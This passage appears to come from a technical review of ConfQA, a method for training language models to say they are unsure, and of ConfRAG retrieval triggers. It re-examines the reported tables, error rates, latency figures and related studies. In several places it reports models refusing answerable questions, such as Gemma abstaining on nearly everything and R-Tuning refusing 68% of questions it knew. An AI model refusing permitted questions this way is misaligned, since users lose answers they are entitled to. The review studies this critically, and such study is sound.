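| Untrained | 52.0 / 22.0 / 26.0 | 44.8 / 34.2 / 21.0 | 20.0 / 44.1 / 35.9 | 58.7 / 15.6 / 25.7 |
| Untrained, dampener | 47.0 / 26.8 / 26.2 | 40.7 / 36.2 / 23.2 | 16.8 / 48.0 / 35.2 | 57.5 / 22.3 / 20.2 |
| R-Tuning, dampener | 24.5 / 67.8 / 7.7 | 25.3 / 70.2 / 4.5 | 3.7 / 83.3 / 13.0 | 31.6 / 55.0 / 13.4 |
| Idk, dampener | 17.0 / 81.5 / 1.5 | 22.0 / 77.0 / 1.0 | 0.6 / 99.1 / 0.2 | 20.7 / 78.2 / 1.1 |
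| ConfQA, no dampener | 49.0 / 33.5 / 17.5 | 43.0 / 42.0 / 16.0 | 17.3 / 55.8 / 26.8 | 57.0 / 19.6 / 23.4 |
| ConfQA, dampener | 31.5 / 63.3 / 5.2 | 32.5 / 63.3 / 4.2 | 4.9 / 93.1 / 2.1 | 39.4 / 56.2 / 4.4 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, which is more reliable than its main table. The main table gives ConfQA without the dampener 49.9% correct on DBpedia, which would make the row add up to 100.9%. It also reports that a version of R-Tuning trained on other questions got 41.7% of SimpleQA wrong, but the appendix shows that this was its result without the dampener. With the dampener, which most of the comparison uses, it got 9.1% wrong.

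According to the abstract, ConfQA reduces hallucination to "below 5%". The DBpedia figure is 5.2%, but with 600 questions the difference is well within sampling error. More importantly, these percentages are shares of all questions, including those the model declined to answer. On SimpleQA, the model answered only 7% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 2.1% of all the questions, so about three in ten of its answers were wrong.

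The reduction in errors is statistically significant on all four sets when both models use the dampener. Without the dampener, it is significant on DBpedia and SimpleQA but not on IMDb (p = 0.051) or CRAG (p = 0.138).

Factuality scores give a less favourable picture.

| Model | DBpedia | IMDb | SimpleQA | CRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.0 | 23.8 | −15.8 | 33.0 |
| Untrained, dampener | 20.8 | 17.5 | −18.4 | 37.2 |
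| R-Tuning, dampener | 16.8 | 20.8 | −9.3 | 18.2 |
| Idk, dampener | 15.5 | 21.0 | 0.4 | 19.6 |
| ConfQA, no dampener | 31.5 | 27.0 | −9.5 | 33.6 |
| ConfQA, dampener | 26.3 | 28.3 | 2.8 | 35.0 |

On CRAG, the untrained model with the dampener scores higher than ConfQA with it (37.2 against 35.0). The difference isn't significant (p = 0.138), but a developer who gave errors and correct answers equal weight would have no reason to train the model for these questions. On DBpedia, ConfQA with the dampener scores almost the same as the untrained model with no instruction. A larger penalty for errors would favour ConfQA in both cases.

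When all three trained models use the dampener, ConfQA has the highest score on every set, but this is partly because the dampener makes Idk abstain on nearly everything. Without the dampener, Idk scores 29.3 on DBpedia, 27.2 on IMDb, −6.2 on SimpleQA and 35.2 on CRAG, which is higher than ConfQA's scores without it on every set except DBpedia. The results therefore don't show that ConfQA's labels are better than Idk's.

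Huang and colleagues recommend using the dampener to eliminate hallucinations and omitting it to keep correct answers while still avoiding some errors. Developers can switch between the two settings without retraining, which is a practical advantage of ConfQA.

### What the dampener does

The researchers attribute ConfQA's success to the dampener and to training on atomic facts. They tested both by changing one part of the method at a time. The table gives correct and wrong answers on DBpedia and CRAG, and the remaining responses are abstentions.

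| Training | DBpedia, no dampener | DBpedia, dampener | CRAG, no dampener | CRAG, dampener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 / 26.0 | 47.0 / 26.2 | 58.7 / 25.7 | 57.5 / 20.2 |
| ConfQA | 49.0 / 17.5 | 31.5 / 5.2 | 57.0 / 23.4 | 39.4 / 4.4 |
| Dampener left out of training | 42.0 / 23.3 | 36.0 / 13.8 | 52.6 / 16.2 | 46.0 / 9.8 |
| MMLU questions instead of DBpedia | 50.5 / 27.7 | 8.2 / 2.0 | 56.1 / 25.1 | 7.0 / 0.3 |
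| True answers as every target | 48.7 / 49.8 | 48.0 / 49.2 | 58.1 / 36.6 | 53.7 / 32.1 |
| Instruction data mixed in | 50.0 / 23.2 | 20.7 / 2.7 | 56.9 / 26.6 | 22.4 / 3.1 |

Without ConfQA training, the dampener instruction doesn't reduce Llama's errors on DBpedia, and it lowers the number of correct answers by five per 100 questions. Training reduces errors even without the dampener, and adding the dampener then removes more than two-thirds of the errors that remain.

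The dampener also affects a model trained without it, though less strongly. Training with it gives higher factuality scores on DBpedia (26.3 against 22.2), IMDb (28.3 against 19.0) and SimpleQA (2.8 against −0.9), but a slightly lower score on CRAG (35.0 against 36.2). This supports the claim that the dampener matters in training, at least for simple questions.

The full prompt also tells the model to be brief and to answer without reasoning, whereas the runs without the dampener used no system prompt. Some of the difference between the two settings may come from those other instructions. Huang and colleagues didn't test the sentence about confidence separately.

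### Do single facts matter?

Huang and colleagues claim that training on atomic facts calibrates the model's confidence and helps it generalise to other kinds of question. This is plausible because a question about one attribute of one entity mostly tests whether the model can recall the fact, while on a harder question the model can also make reasoning errors. An answer of "I am unsure" to a simple question should therefore more reliably indicate missing knowledge.

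To test this, they trained a model the same way on 3,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from mathematics to law. With the dampener, this model abstained on 90% of DBpedia questions and 99% of SimpleQA. The researchers suspect that the variety of tasks in MMLU lowered the model's overall confidence, but their results count against this explanation. A general loss of confidence should also have shown up without the dampener, yet the same model then answered about as often as the untrained one and made slightly more errors on DBpedia.

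A simpler explanation is that the model learned to associate the dampener with refusing. It had seen the dampener only with multiple-choice questions, and it mostly refused when the dampener came with an open question. The number of refusals in training can't be the whole cause. The untrained model gets 82.7% of MMLU right when given five worked examples, so probably only about a fifth of the training targets were admissions of uncertainty, compared with about half for DBpedia.

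If so, the experiment shows that training on multiple-choice questions transfers badly to open ones, but not that single facts are better than complex ones. A cleaner test would use open questions in both training sets and change only the number of facts each question requires.

The R-Tuning results also give little support to the idea that single facts are generally better for teaching a model when to abstain. Huang and colleagues trained R-Tuning once on single facts from DBpedia and once on MMLU. With the dampener, the DBpedia version scored higher for factuality on DBpedia (16.8 against 16.0) and IMDb (20.8 against 16.9), while the MMLU version scored higher on SimpleQA (−3.3 against −9.3) and CRAG (19.2 against 18.2). If single facts were generally better, the DBpedia version should have done better more consistently outside DBpedia.

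### What the targets teach

When Huang and colleagues used the true answer as the target for every DBpedia question, errors on DBpedia with the dampener rose from 26.2% for the untrained model to 49.2%. On SimpleQA they rose from 35.2% to 68.4%. The training questions were the same as in ConfQA, so ConfQA's benefit must come from the admissions of uncertainty, not from practice with simple facts.

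ConfQA interprets this as consistent with earlier findings that teaching a model new facts in fine-tuning encourages hallucination. The result also bears on the disagreement between Gekhman's and Kaplan's papers about the cause. The interference that Kaplan and colleagues describe should reduce correct answers, but here they rose slightly, from 47.0% to 48.0%. Abstention fell from 26.8% to 2.8%, and nearly all the extra answers were wrong, which looks much more like a habit of guessing than interference. But the unfamiliar facts may not have caused the habit, since training on 3,000 targets that all contain answers might teach a model to answer everything even if it already knew all the facts. Training on the same number of known facts would show whether unfamiliarity matters.

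R-Tuning may have the same problem, since it also trains on true answers that the model failed to give. Without the dampener, R-Tuning on DBpedia questions raised errors on DBpedia from 26.0% to 39.7%.

Another test mixed ConfQA's training set with 10,000 examples from Tulu 3, an open dataset for training models to follow instructions. With the dampener, the model then answered far fewer questions, and its factuality score was lower on all four sets. Huang and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of data conflict, since one trains the model to admit doubt and the other trains it to supply facts. But as with MMLU, the model behaved much like the untrained one without the dampener, so it may have learned to abstain mainly in response to that instruction. Either explanation would be a problem for developers who want to include ConfQA in a model's general training, although the researchers tried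 only one mixture.

The wording of the targets matters less. Training on the model's own correct replies instead of DBpedia's answers produced a somewhat more cautious model. On CRAG with the dampener, it answered 32.7% of questions correctly and 3.3% incorrectly, compared with 39.4% and 4.4% for ConfQA. This variant had a lower factuality score than ConfQA on all four sets, so taking the answer text from the graph seems to do no harm when the model already knows the fact.

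### Labels from a single answer

ConfQA uses one reply per question to decide whether the model knows the answer. If the model gets a question right in 9 of 20 attempts, the question's label depends largely on chance. ConfQA trains the model to answer such questions after a lucky guess and to abstain after a slip like "Maharashtra".

*Purging the Gray Zone* measures how much this noise matters, although it doesn't test ConfQA itself. The method it proposes, GeoDe, trains a linear probe on 10,000 trivia questions to predict from the model's activations whether it will answer correctly. If x stands for the activations at the end of a question, and w and b for the probe's learned weights and offset, the signed distance from the probe's dividing line is

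$$d(x) = \frac{w\cdot x + b}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

A large positive d means that the model can probably answer the question correctly, and a large negative d means that it probably can't. A value near zero is inconclusive. GeoDe applies the probe to new questions, keeps the quarter with d farthest from zero and fine-tunes the model on only those. The training target is the true answer for questions with a positive d and "I don't know" for the rest.

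The table compares three ways of choosing the labels for Llama3-8B. The score, which An and Xu also used for FISCORE, rewards both answering known questions and abstaining on the rest. Only TriviaQA comes from the same source as the training questions.

| Labels based on | TriviaQA | NaturalQuestions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model's reply was correct | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
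| The probe | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| The probe, clearest quarter only | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |

Models trained on labels from a single reply, as in ConfQA, scored about 3 to 5 points lower than those trained with GeoDe. Most of GeoDe's gain on SciQ and SimpleQA came from dropping the doubtful questions, since the probe's labels alone helped little on SciQ and worsened results on SimpleQA. With Qwen3-8B, GeoDe gained 0.5 to 2.9 points. So noisy labels are a weakness, but a fairly small one in these models. Fixing it would also make ConfQA less simple, because the developer would need to train a probe and discard three-quarters of the questions.

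### Long answers and general knowledge

Huang and colleagues found little sign that training a model to answer single questions with a name or an admission of doubt made it worse at other tasks. After training, its score rose from 82.7% to 82.8% on MMLU and fell from 66.3% to 65.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version.

They also tested it on three sets of prompts that call for long answers: 250 from LongFact about specific objects; 241 from AlpacaFact, a set of user instructions, that request facts; and 183 that request biographies. They left out the dampener and asked for as many specific details as possible. An automatic scorer, VeriScore, extracted the checkable claims from each answer and looked for support in Google search results. Precision is the share of claims with support. Recall compares the number of supported claims with the number expected for that type of prompt.

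| Prompts | Precision, untrained → ConfQA | Recall, untrained → ConfQA | Prompts ConfQA declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 64.5 → 67.0 | 65.4 → 67.7 | 0.8% |
| AlpacaFact | 62.3 → 62.2 | 71.0 → 71.1 | 0.4% |
| Biographies | 35.4 → 42.0 | 40.3 → 46.5 | 12.6% |

The biography results suggest that training on single facts makes long answers more accurate, but how strongly depends on how the averages treat the 23 or so people whose biographies the trained model declined to write. If the averages leave them out, the trained model was scored on an easier set. If the untrained model got nothing right about those 23 people, dropping them from its averages would alone raise its precision from 35.4 to 40.5 and its recall from 40.3 to 46.1, most of the way to ConfQA's figures. If the averages instead count declined biographies as zero, the gain on the biographies the trained model did write is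 larger than it appears.

This objection applies less to LongFact, where the model declined only about two of the 250 prompts, but the gain there is small. ConfQA therefore doesn't visibly harm long answers. It hasn't been shown to teach the model to leave doubtful claims out of them, which methods such as UNITcut and Recall Rewrite try to do directly.

### Smaller models

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-3-4B, again with 3,000 DBpedia questions. The cells show correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, all with the dampener.

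| Model | DBpedia | IMDb | SimpleQA | CRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 12.0 / 64.2 / 23.5 | 14.7 / 56.7 / 28.3 | 1.7 / 71.5 / 26.8 | 15.7 / 57.8 / 26.5 |
| Qwen, ConfQA | 8.3 / 88.7 / 3.0 | 12.7 / 74.0 / 13.3 | 0.8 / 86.1 / 13.1 | 8.3 / 85.2 / 6.5 |
| Gemma, untrained | 20.5 / 4.3 / 75.2 | 19.5 / 0.3 / 80.2 | 3.7 / 0.9 / 95.4 | 29.1 / 2.6 / 68.2 |
| Gemma, ConfQA | 6.0 / 92.2 / 1.8 | 9.0 / 85.2 / 5.8 | 0.2 / 97.2 / 2.5 | 3.3 / 95.0 / 1.7 |

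Qwen's errors fell to 3% on DBpedia, but it still got 13% wrong on both IMDb and SimpleQA, so its training to abstain didn't transfer well to other questions. Gemma met or came close to the 5% target on every benchmark, but only by answering very few questions. Its correct answers fell from 29.1% to 3.3% on CRAG, and it answered about nine of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions correctly.

Factuality scores rose sharply, as ConfQA emphasises, but the untrained models started far below zero. A model that abstained on every question would score 0. The trained Qwen scores below that on IMDb (−0.6) and SimpleQA (−12.3), as does the trained Gemma on SimpleQA (−2.3).

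These models know much less than Llama-3.1-70B. Before training, each got only about a fifth of the DBpedia test questions right without the dampener, so around four-fifths of their training targets were probably admissions of uncertainty. R-Tuning had the same difficulty with small models on exam questions. But size may not be the only reason for the weaker results, because the learning rate was also 200 times higher than in the Llama experiment. Before training, the dampener also made Qwen abstain much more often but had no apparent effect on Gemma.

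### Later work

Almost all the direct evidence about ConfQA comes from the team that developed it, and there seems to be no independent replication. The closest follow-up is TruthRL, the reinforcement learning method, which shares six authors with ConfQA and uses the same factuality score by default.

Wei and colleagues compare TruthRL with a form of supervised training that they call R-Tuning, which is related to ConfQA, but not with ConfQA itself. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and used "I don't know" as the target only if all 256 were wrong. The figures are for correct and wrong answers, averaged over four question sets, without retrieved documents.

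| Model | Supervised labels | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.9 / 33.5 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.8 / 11.3 | 18.6 / 12.9 |

Llama gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones when trained with TruthRL than with supervised training. Qwen gave nearly twice as many correct answers with TruthRL and only slightly more wrong ones. These results are weak evidence that ConfQA, too, might lose fewer correct answers if its developers replaced the fixed targets with rewards. The evidence is weak because the supervised baseline chose its labels by a very different rule from ConfQA's. If a model gets a question right once in 256 attempts, the baseline trains it to answer, whereas ConfQA would almost certainly train it to say that it is unsure.

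## Looking the answer up when the model is unsure

When a model trained with ConfQA abstains, the user still has no answer. A system can then look the fact up, which may recover correct answers that the model withheld and add others that it could not have produced alone. Lookup can also reintroduce errors, because the search may return the wrong information or the model may misinterpret the results.

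### Fetching a fact from a knowledge graph

Suppose a user asks which country Maharashtra Metro Rail Corporation Limited is located in. A program can get the answer from a knowledge graph in three steps:

1. Identify the entity. The program matches the name in the question to one entry in the graph. This is hard when several things share a name. For a question about the film *Parasite*, the program may need the year 2019 to tell it apart from a 1982 film with the same title.
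2. Find the attribute. Users may write "located in", "based in" or "from", and the program has to translate all of these into the graph's own label, "country".
3. Read the value. The program asks the graph what it stores for that entity and attribute, and gets "India".

For a question that combines facts, the program repeats the last two steps. To find the capital of the country where the company is located, it looks up the country, takes the result, "India", as the new entity and looks up its capital.

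The first two steps require interpretation, and developers often use a language model for them. The third is exact. If the graph has no value for the attribute, the program gets nothing, which is a clear reason to abstain. But if the program picked the wrong entity, it gets that entity's exact value, which doesn't answer the original question.

A web search returns passages from the pages that seem most relevant, whereas a knowledge graph returns a stored value. The web covers far more than any graph, including details such as the month a service pack came out. However, a search nearly always returns something, even when no page contains the answer, so the model must determine whether a passage answers the question. It may answer with a name or date that belongs to something else.

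Meta's lookup system queries Bing and a knowledge graph, then passes the results to Llama-3.1-70B, which writes the answer. In its first version, *ConfQA* (2025) counts web pages as well as graph records as symbolic knowledge, so the system is grounded in symbolic knowledge only in this looser sense. Huang and colleagues report results only for the two sources combined, so the graph's contribution is unknown.

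### How ConfRAG decides

Huang and colleagues called the system Dual Neural Knowledge in June 2025 and renamed it ConfRAG in September. It treats two kinds of question differently:

- If the answer changes over time, as a share price does, the system always uses retrieval.
- If the answer is fixed, the fine-tuned model and the retrieval software start at the same time. If the model answers, the system stops the retrieval and shows the model's answer. If the model says that it is unsure, the system waits for the retrieved answer.

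The introduction to the September version states this rule backwards, but the method section states it correctly. The CRAG test set leaves out facts that change over time, so it doesn't measure how well the system handles them.

The abstract of the June version mentions potential accuracy "beyond 95%". This ceiling assumes that retrieval correctly answers every question it receives, leaving only the model's own errors. On CRAG, the fine-tuned model gets 4.4% of questions wrong, so the ceiling is 95.6%. The paper gives a ceiling of 95.1% for SimpleQA, but the same calculation gives about 98%. The researchers may have subtracted the model's share of correct answers (4.9%) from 100% instead of its share of wrong ones.

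With real retrieval, accuracy was 77.2% on SimpleQA and 62.3% on CRAG. The cells below show correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers as percentages of all questions.

| System | SimpleQA | CRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no retrieval | 20.0 / 44.1 / 35.9 | 58.7 / 15.6 / 25.7 |
| ConfQA with dampener, no retrieval | 4.9 / 93.1 / 2.1 | 39.4 / 56.2 / 4.4 |
| Retrieval for every question | 78.1 / 11.5 / 10.5 | 61.1 / 15.1 / 23.8 |
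| ConfRAG | 77.2 / 11.4 / 11.5 | 62.3 / 14.2 / 23.5 |

Lookup works very well on SimpleQA. On CRAG, it recovers all the correct answers that training lost, but it also brings back most of the errors that training avoided. ConfQA training avoids 21.3 errors per 100 questions, and lookup adds 19.1. Per 100 questions, ConfRAG gives only 3.6 more correct answers and 2.2 fewer wrong ones than the untrained model.

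### Errors on the questions sent to retrieval

The paper doesn't report separate results for the questions that ConfRAG sends to retrieval, but subtracting ConfQA's own answers from ConfRAG's totals gives an estimate. This estimate assumes the fine-tuned model answered the same way in both tests.

| Per 100 questions | SimpleQA | CRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to retrieval | 93.1 | 56.2 |
| Of these, correct | 72.3 | 22.9 |
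| Of these, no answer | 11.4 | 14.2 |
| Of these, wrong | 9.4 | 19.1 |
| Error rate on questions sent | 10% | 34% |

On CRAG, about a third of the questions sent to retrieval get a wrong answer. Of the questions that do get an answer, 45% are answered wrongly.

Lookup therefore adds only 1.2 correct answers for each wrong one on CRAG, compared with 7.7 on SimpleQA. On questions like CRAG's, letting the model abstain is better than lookup if a wrong answer does more than 1.2 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, ConfQA without retrieval averages 0.26 points per CRAG question and ConfRAG averages −0.08.

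Huang and colleagues attribute the weak CRAG result to questions that require reasoning over the retrieved material, which their simple retrieval system handles poorly. The choice of which questions to send to retrieval probably matters too. Assuming retrieval gives the same answers in ConfRAG as when the system retrieves for every question, it correctly answers about 87% of the CRAG questions that ConfQA answers on its own, but only 41% of those that ConfQA is unsure about and so needs retrieval for. ConfQA's training also doesn't improve the retrieval-based answers, because an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B writes them.

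### How much time and retrieval it saves

According to the abstract, the system cuts unnecessary retrievals by over 30%, but the main text of the September version gives savings of 5–19%. The share of questions that ConfQA answers without needing retrieval varies even more, from 44% on CRAG and 37% on each half of Head-to-Tail to 7% on SimpleQA. Developers could expect large savings only if their users mostly asked about things the model knew.

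Even these shares may overstate the money saved. Retrieval starts on every question and stops when the model answers, so the system may already have sent a search that the provider charges for.

Huang and colleagues report that the median response time on CRAG falls from 1,900 milliseconds with retrieval for every question to 1,278 with ConfRAG, a saving of about 620. They seem to have calculated this figure instead of measuring it. The model's median time is 480 ms without retrieval, and

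$$0.438 \times 480 + 0.562 \times 1900 = 1278$$

where 0.438 and 0.562 are the shares of CRAG questions that the model answers and that go to retrieval. The same formula exactly reproduces the SimpleQA median and both reported 90th percentiles, the times within which 90% of responses arrive.

Averaging two medians doesn't give the median of the combined system, and the same is true of 90th percentiles. More than half of CRAG questions still require retrieval, so the slowest tenth of all responses would be roughly the slowest 18% of retrievals. The combined system's 90th percentile should therefore be well above retrieval's median of 1,900 ms, but the paper reports 1,955 ms. An average saving of around 600 ms is plausible, but the slowest responses would probably improve less than the paper suggests.

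### Scoring the trigger

The rule that decides when to retrieve is called a trigger. Huang and colleagues also score ConfQA's "I am unsure" as a trigger, using precision (the share of retrievals that were needed) and recall (the share of needed retrievals that took place). They count a retrieval as needed if the untrained model abstains or answers wrongly. If G is the percentage of such questions, M is the percentage on which the fine-tuned model is unsure and W is the percentage it gets wrong, they use

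$$\text{precision} = \frac{\min(G, M)}{M}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\min(G, M)}{\min(G, M) + W}$$

The precision formula is a simplified form of theirs. On DBpedia, G is 48.0, M is 63.3 and W is 5.2, so precision is 76% and recall is 90%.

These formulas compare totals that may count different questions. Suppose a model gets 48 of 100 questions wrong, and a trigger picks 48 of the 100 at random. The model would have gotten about 23 of those wrong, so the trigger's real precision would be about 48%. The formula gives 100% because both totals are 48. ConfQA's real precision on DBpedia could be close to 76% or well below it.

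### Triggers that act while the model writes

Earlier methods decided when to search based on the probability of individual tokens. FLARE, from 2023, has the model draft its next sentence and checks the probability of each token. If the model drafts "Scott McGrew is a film director" and gives "film" a low probability, the system runs a search and has the model rewrite the sentence. This can happen at every sentence, so one answer may need several searches in a row. Huang and colleagues present ConfRAG as an improvement because it makes one decision about the whole fact and usually needs one search.

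*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes several variations. DRAGIN combines token probabilities with attention, a measure of how much the model draws on each earlier word. SeaKR uses the model's internal activations. Self-RAG trains the model to write special tokens that indicate whether it needs to search, whether a passage is relevant and whether the passage supports the answer.

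Training seems to make retrieval triggers more selective. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compares several triggers on 500 questions from each of five datasets. A model trained to state its confidence retrieved on 48% of questions and matched the reference answer exactly on 41.6%. One trained to print a marker when uncertain retrieved on 61% and matched on 40.9%. Both scored higher than FLARE and DRAGIN, which retrieved far more often. Some of the improvement may come from how training changed the answers themselves, rather than from better-timed searches.

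GRIP, a method that trains the model to start its own searches, also uses few searches. According to *Retrieval as Generation* (2026), each training example contained at most three. When allowed up to ten, the model still mostly used two or fewer, though it used more than three on 3% to 17% of questions, depending on the question set.

### What a trigger has to predict

Retrieval does not correct every wrong answer, and it can cause the model to miss a question it would have answered correctly without it. *When Should Active RAG Retrieve?* (2026) reports a manual check of 60 apparent cases of such harm, of which 52 were real. In most of these, the model compared facts incorrectly or switched to another entity in the retrieved text. The annotators usually blamed the model's use of the text, not an obviously bad search result.

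A good trigger must therefore predict how much retrieval will help. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, express this mathematically. For a question q, let D(q) be +1 if retrieval turns a wrong answer into a right one (a rescue), −1 if it does the opposite (a harm) and 0 if it makes no difference. Suppose a trigger sends a set S of questions to retrieval. Compared with sending the same number at random, it raises accuracy by

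$$\text{Cov}\big(\mathbf{1}[q \in S],\; D(q)\big)$$

where the first term is 1 if the question is in S and 0 otherwise. The covariance is positive only if the chosen questions gain more from retrieval than the average question does.

They also prove a limit on what any trigger can achieve. Suppose retrieval changes the model's answer from wrong to right on a share ρ⁺ of questions, and from right to wrong on a share ρ⁻. A perfect trigger, which is right whenever either option is right, beats the better of "always retrieve" and "never retrieve" by exactly min(ρ⁺, ρ⁻). This is because, compared with the perfect trigger, always retrieving loses only the ρ⁻ share and never retrieving loses only the ρ⁺ share.

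Dong and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, using about 2,000 questions in each of seven settings. The passages came from a small pool that usually contained the answer in some settings, and from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages in others. The model first answered without retrieval. The system took the mean log-probability of that answer as the model's confidence, and used zero, one or five passages depending on it.

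Most earlier studies compared such systems with one that always retrieves many passages. Dong and colleagues used a harder comparison, the best simple policy with the same cap on the average number of passages. A simple policy ignores the question and retrieves either a fixed number of passages or one of two numbers chosen at random. The table shows results in percentage points for an average of at most two passages per question, except for rescues and harms, which are for five passages.

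| Questions and model | Passages from | Rescued | Harmed | Gain over simple policy | Gain at equal response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B | Pool | 33.7 | 3.7 | +1.1 | −3.0 |
| NaturalQuestions, 8B | Pool | 44.3 | 2.1 | +0.2 | −3.3 |
| MS MARCO, 8B | Pool | 18.9 | 2.8 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| TriviaQA, 8B | Wikipedia | 14.7 | 13.2 | +5.1 | +4.4 |
| NaturalQuestions, 8B | Wikipedia | 16.9 | 8.4 | +0.6 | −2.7 |
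| TriviaQA, 32B | Wikipedia | 9.2 | 15.8 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| NaturalQuestions, 32B | Wikipedia | 12.3 | 12.5 | +3.5 | +3.2 |

When passages came from a good pool, retrieval did little harm, so skipping it gained little. A simple policy that could also use two or three passages did slightly better than the trigger on two of the pools. On Wikipedia, retrieval turned many correct answers into wrong ones, and the trigger sometimes helped a good deal. The larger model's gain on NaturalQuestions is doubtful, however. It shrank from 3.5 points to 0.6 when answers had to match the reference exactly, because the model wrote longer answers when given passages.

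When retrieval was capped at an average of half a passage per question, triggering it on low confidence did better in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. So when a system can't retrieve for every question, it helps to search where the model's confidence is lowest. But confidence was a poor guide to how many passages to retrieve. Among questions where the added text changed whether the answer was right, confidence separated corrected answers from newly wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74 for the first passage, but only 0.44 to 0.58 for the step from one passage to five.

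When Dong and colleagues recalibrated the confidence scores in 50 combinations of setting and signal, the system made the same decisions as before in every case, as one would expect when thresholds are tuned on graded questions. Inflated confidence therefore doesn't necessarily stop a model from triggering retrieval.

The last column of the table includes the time the model spends on its first answer. For the 8B model on TriviaQA, the first answer takes 107 ms, compared with 132 to 146 ms for retrieving one passage and answering from it. To save any time, a trigger that chooses between retrieving no passages and retrieving one would have to skip retrieval on roughly 73% to 96% of questions, depending on the setting. ConfRAG avoids the delay by running the model and retrieval in parallel, but it may discard the results of some searches.

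Huang and colleagues compared ConfRAG with using retrieval for every question, but not with using it for a random subset. That comparison can be roughly estimated from their results. Using retrieval for a random 56.2% of CRAG questions and the untrained model for the rest would give about 60.0% right and 24.6% wrong answers. ConfRAG got 62.3% right and 23.5% wrong. On SimpleQA, the random mixture would get about 74.1% right, compared with ConfRAG's 77.2%. ConfQA's trigger seems to add 2 to 3 points of accuracy over choosing at random, though the CRAG difference could be due to chance because that test had only 642 questions.

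### Triggers for commercial models

Many providers don't give access to a model's weights, which ConfQA requires, or to its token probabilities. Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, therefore tested using a model's stated confidence to decide when to retrieve. They ran three models, which a gateway service listed as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 3,000 questions from six sets. Their method, BeyondUncertainty, prompts the model for an answer and its confidence in that answer. If the confidence is below a threshold tuned for that model, the system retrieves up to five passages and prompts the model again.

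GPT-5.5's confidence was far too high, averaging 85% when only 36% of its final answers exactly matched the reference. Its confidence still somewhat predicted which questions would benefit from retrieval, with an AUROC of 0.63.

BeyondUncertainty averaged 0.483 on a score for word overlap with the reference answer, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.467 for always retrieving and 0.401 for never retrieving. It scored higher than always retrieving by a statistically significant margin in only two of the 18 combinations of model and question set, and significantly lower in one other.

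The trigger probably didn't cause even this small advantage. GPT-5.5 used retrieval for 98.5% of its questions, almost the same as always retrieving, yet its average gain was also about 0.016. On one question set it retrieved for every question and still scored 0.015 higher. Something else must explain those gains, perhaps random variation between runs, since the researchers couldn't set GPT-5.5's temperature to zero.

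The system used 20% fewer passages than always retrieving, but 28% more tokens, because it made an extra request for an answer and a confidence level. It would save money only where searches cost much more than generating text.

*AB-RAG* (2026) describes a system that checks its confidence again after retrieving evidence. It writes an answer, estimates its confidence from three signals, and retrieves more evidence until its confidence estimate is high enough or its budget runs out. For models that don't provide token probabilities, it uses agreement between repeated answers. The method didn't help a small model. One of its signals, consistency between the answer and the evidence, failed on short answers, which is a serious limitation for factual questions because the correct answer is often a single name or date.

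### Abstaining after retrieval

When a search fails, a system should ideally abstain or fall back on the model's own knowledge. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies this idea to models that grade other models' answers. The grader retrieves if it is unsure and abstains if it is still unsure afterwards. Retrieval lowered its uncertainty on most questions but raised it on 14% to 29%, especially when the passages were only partly relevant or disagreed. In these cases, a second uncertainty threshold, applied after retrieval, makes the grader abstain. ConfRAG has no such threshold and leaves the decision to abstain to the untrained Llama.

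Irrelevant documents can also make a model refuse questions that it could otherwise answer. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (AAAI-26), Zhou, Huang and colleagues first sampled answers without documents to find out which questions the model knew. They then added ten documents that resembled relevant ones but didn't contain the answer. Qwen-2.5-7B had refused none of the questions it knew, but with these documents it refused 35.5% of them. When one of the ten documents contained the answer, it again refused none.

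Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned the model in several ways. They used the version of R-Tuning that replaces the answer on questions without documents. They also used in-context fine-tuning, which puts documents in the training prompts. One version used only irrelevant documents, so the model had to answer from memory or refuse. Another used only relevant documents and always trained the model to give the correct answer. The cells show correct answers, refusals and wrong answers per 100 questions, calculated from the paper's precision and refusal rates.

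| Training | No documents | Ten irrelevant | One relevant, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 / 3 / 57 | 11 / 36 / 53 | 86 / 0 / 14 |
| R-Tuning | 32 / 19 / 49 | 8 / 72 / 20 | 79 / 7 / 14 |
| In-context, irrelevant documents | 40 / 10 / 49 | 33 / 42 / 24 | 64 / 23 / 13 |
| In-context, relevant documents | 44 / 0 / 56 | 40 / 0 / 60 | 83 / 0 / 17 |

When given ten irrelevant documents, the untrained model gave 29 fewer correct answers per 100 questions and only 4 fewer wrong ones, so it lost about 7 correct answers for each error avoided. Withholding answers at random would have lost only 0.7 correct answers per error avoided. The documents evidently make the model more cautious, but also lead it to give wrong answers to questions that it would otherwise have got right.

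R-Tuning made the refusals worse. When given irrelevant documents, the model refused 68% of the questions it could have answered correctly. Training with irrelevant documents in the prompt worked much better in that situation. The resulting model gave three times as many correct answers as the untrained model and made fewer than half as many errors. But when a relevant document was present, it often refused to answer instead of using the document. It then gave 22 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than the untrained model and made only one fewer error.

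The researchers deliberately made the test harsh by choosing irrelevant documents that would be hard to recognise as irrelevant. Still, it shows that a model can learn when to abstain if it is answering from memory without learning when to do so if it is answering from documents. A developer who added retrieval to a model trained to abstain would need to test the two together. GRACE, a method from January 2026, jointly trains models to use evidence and to abstain.

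Zhou and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no further training. It compares the model's uncertainty with and without the documents:

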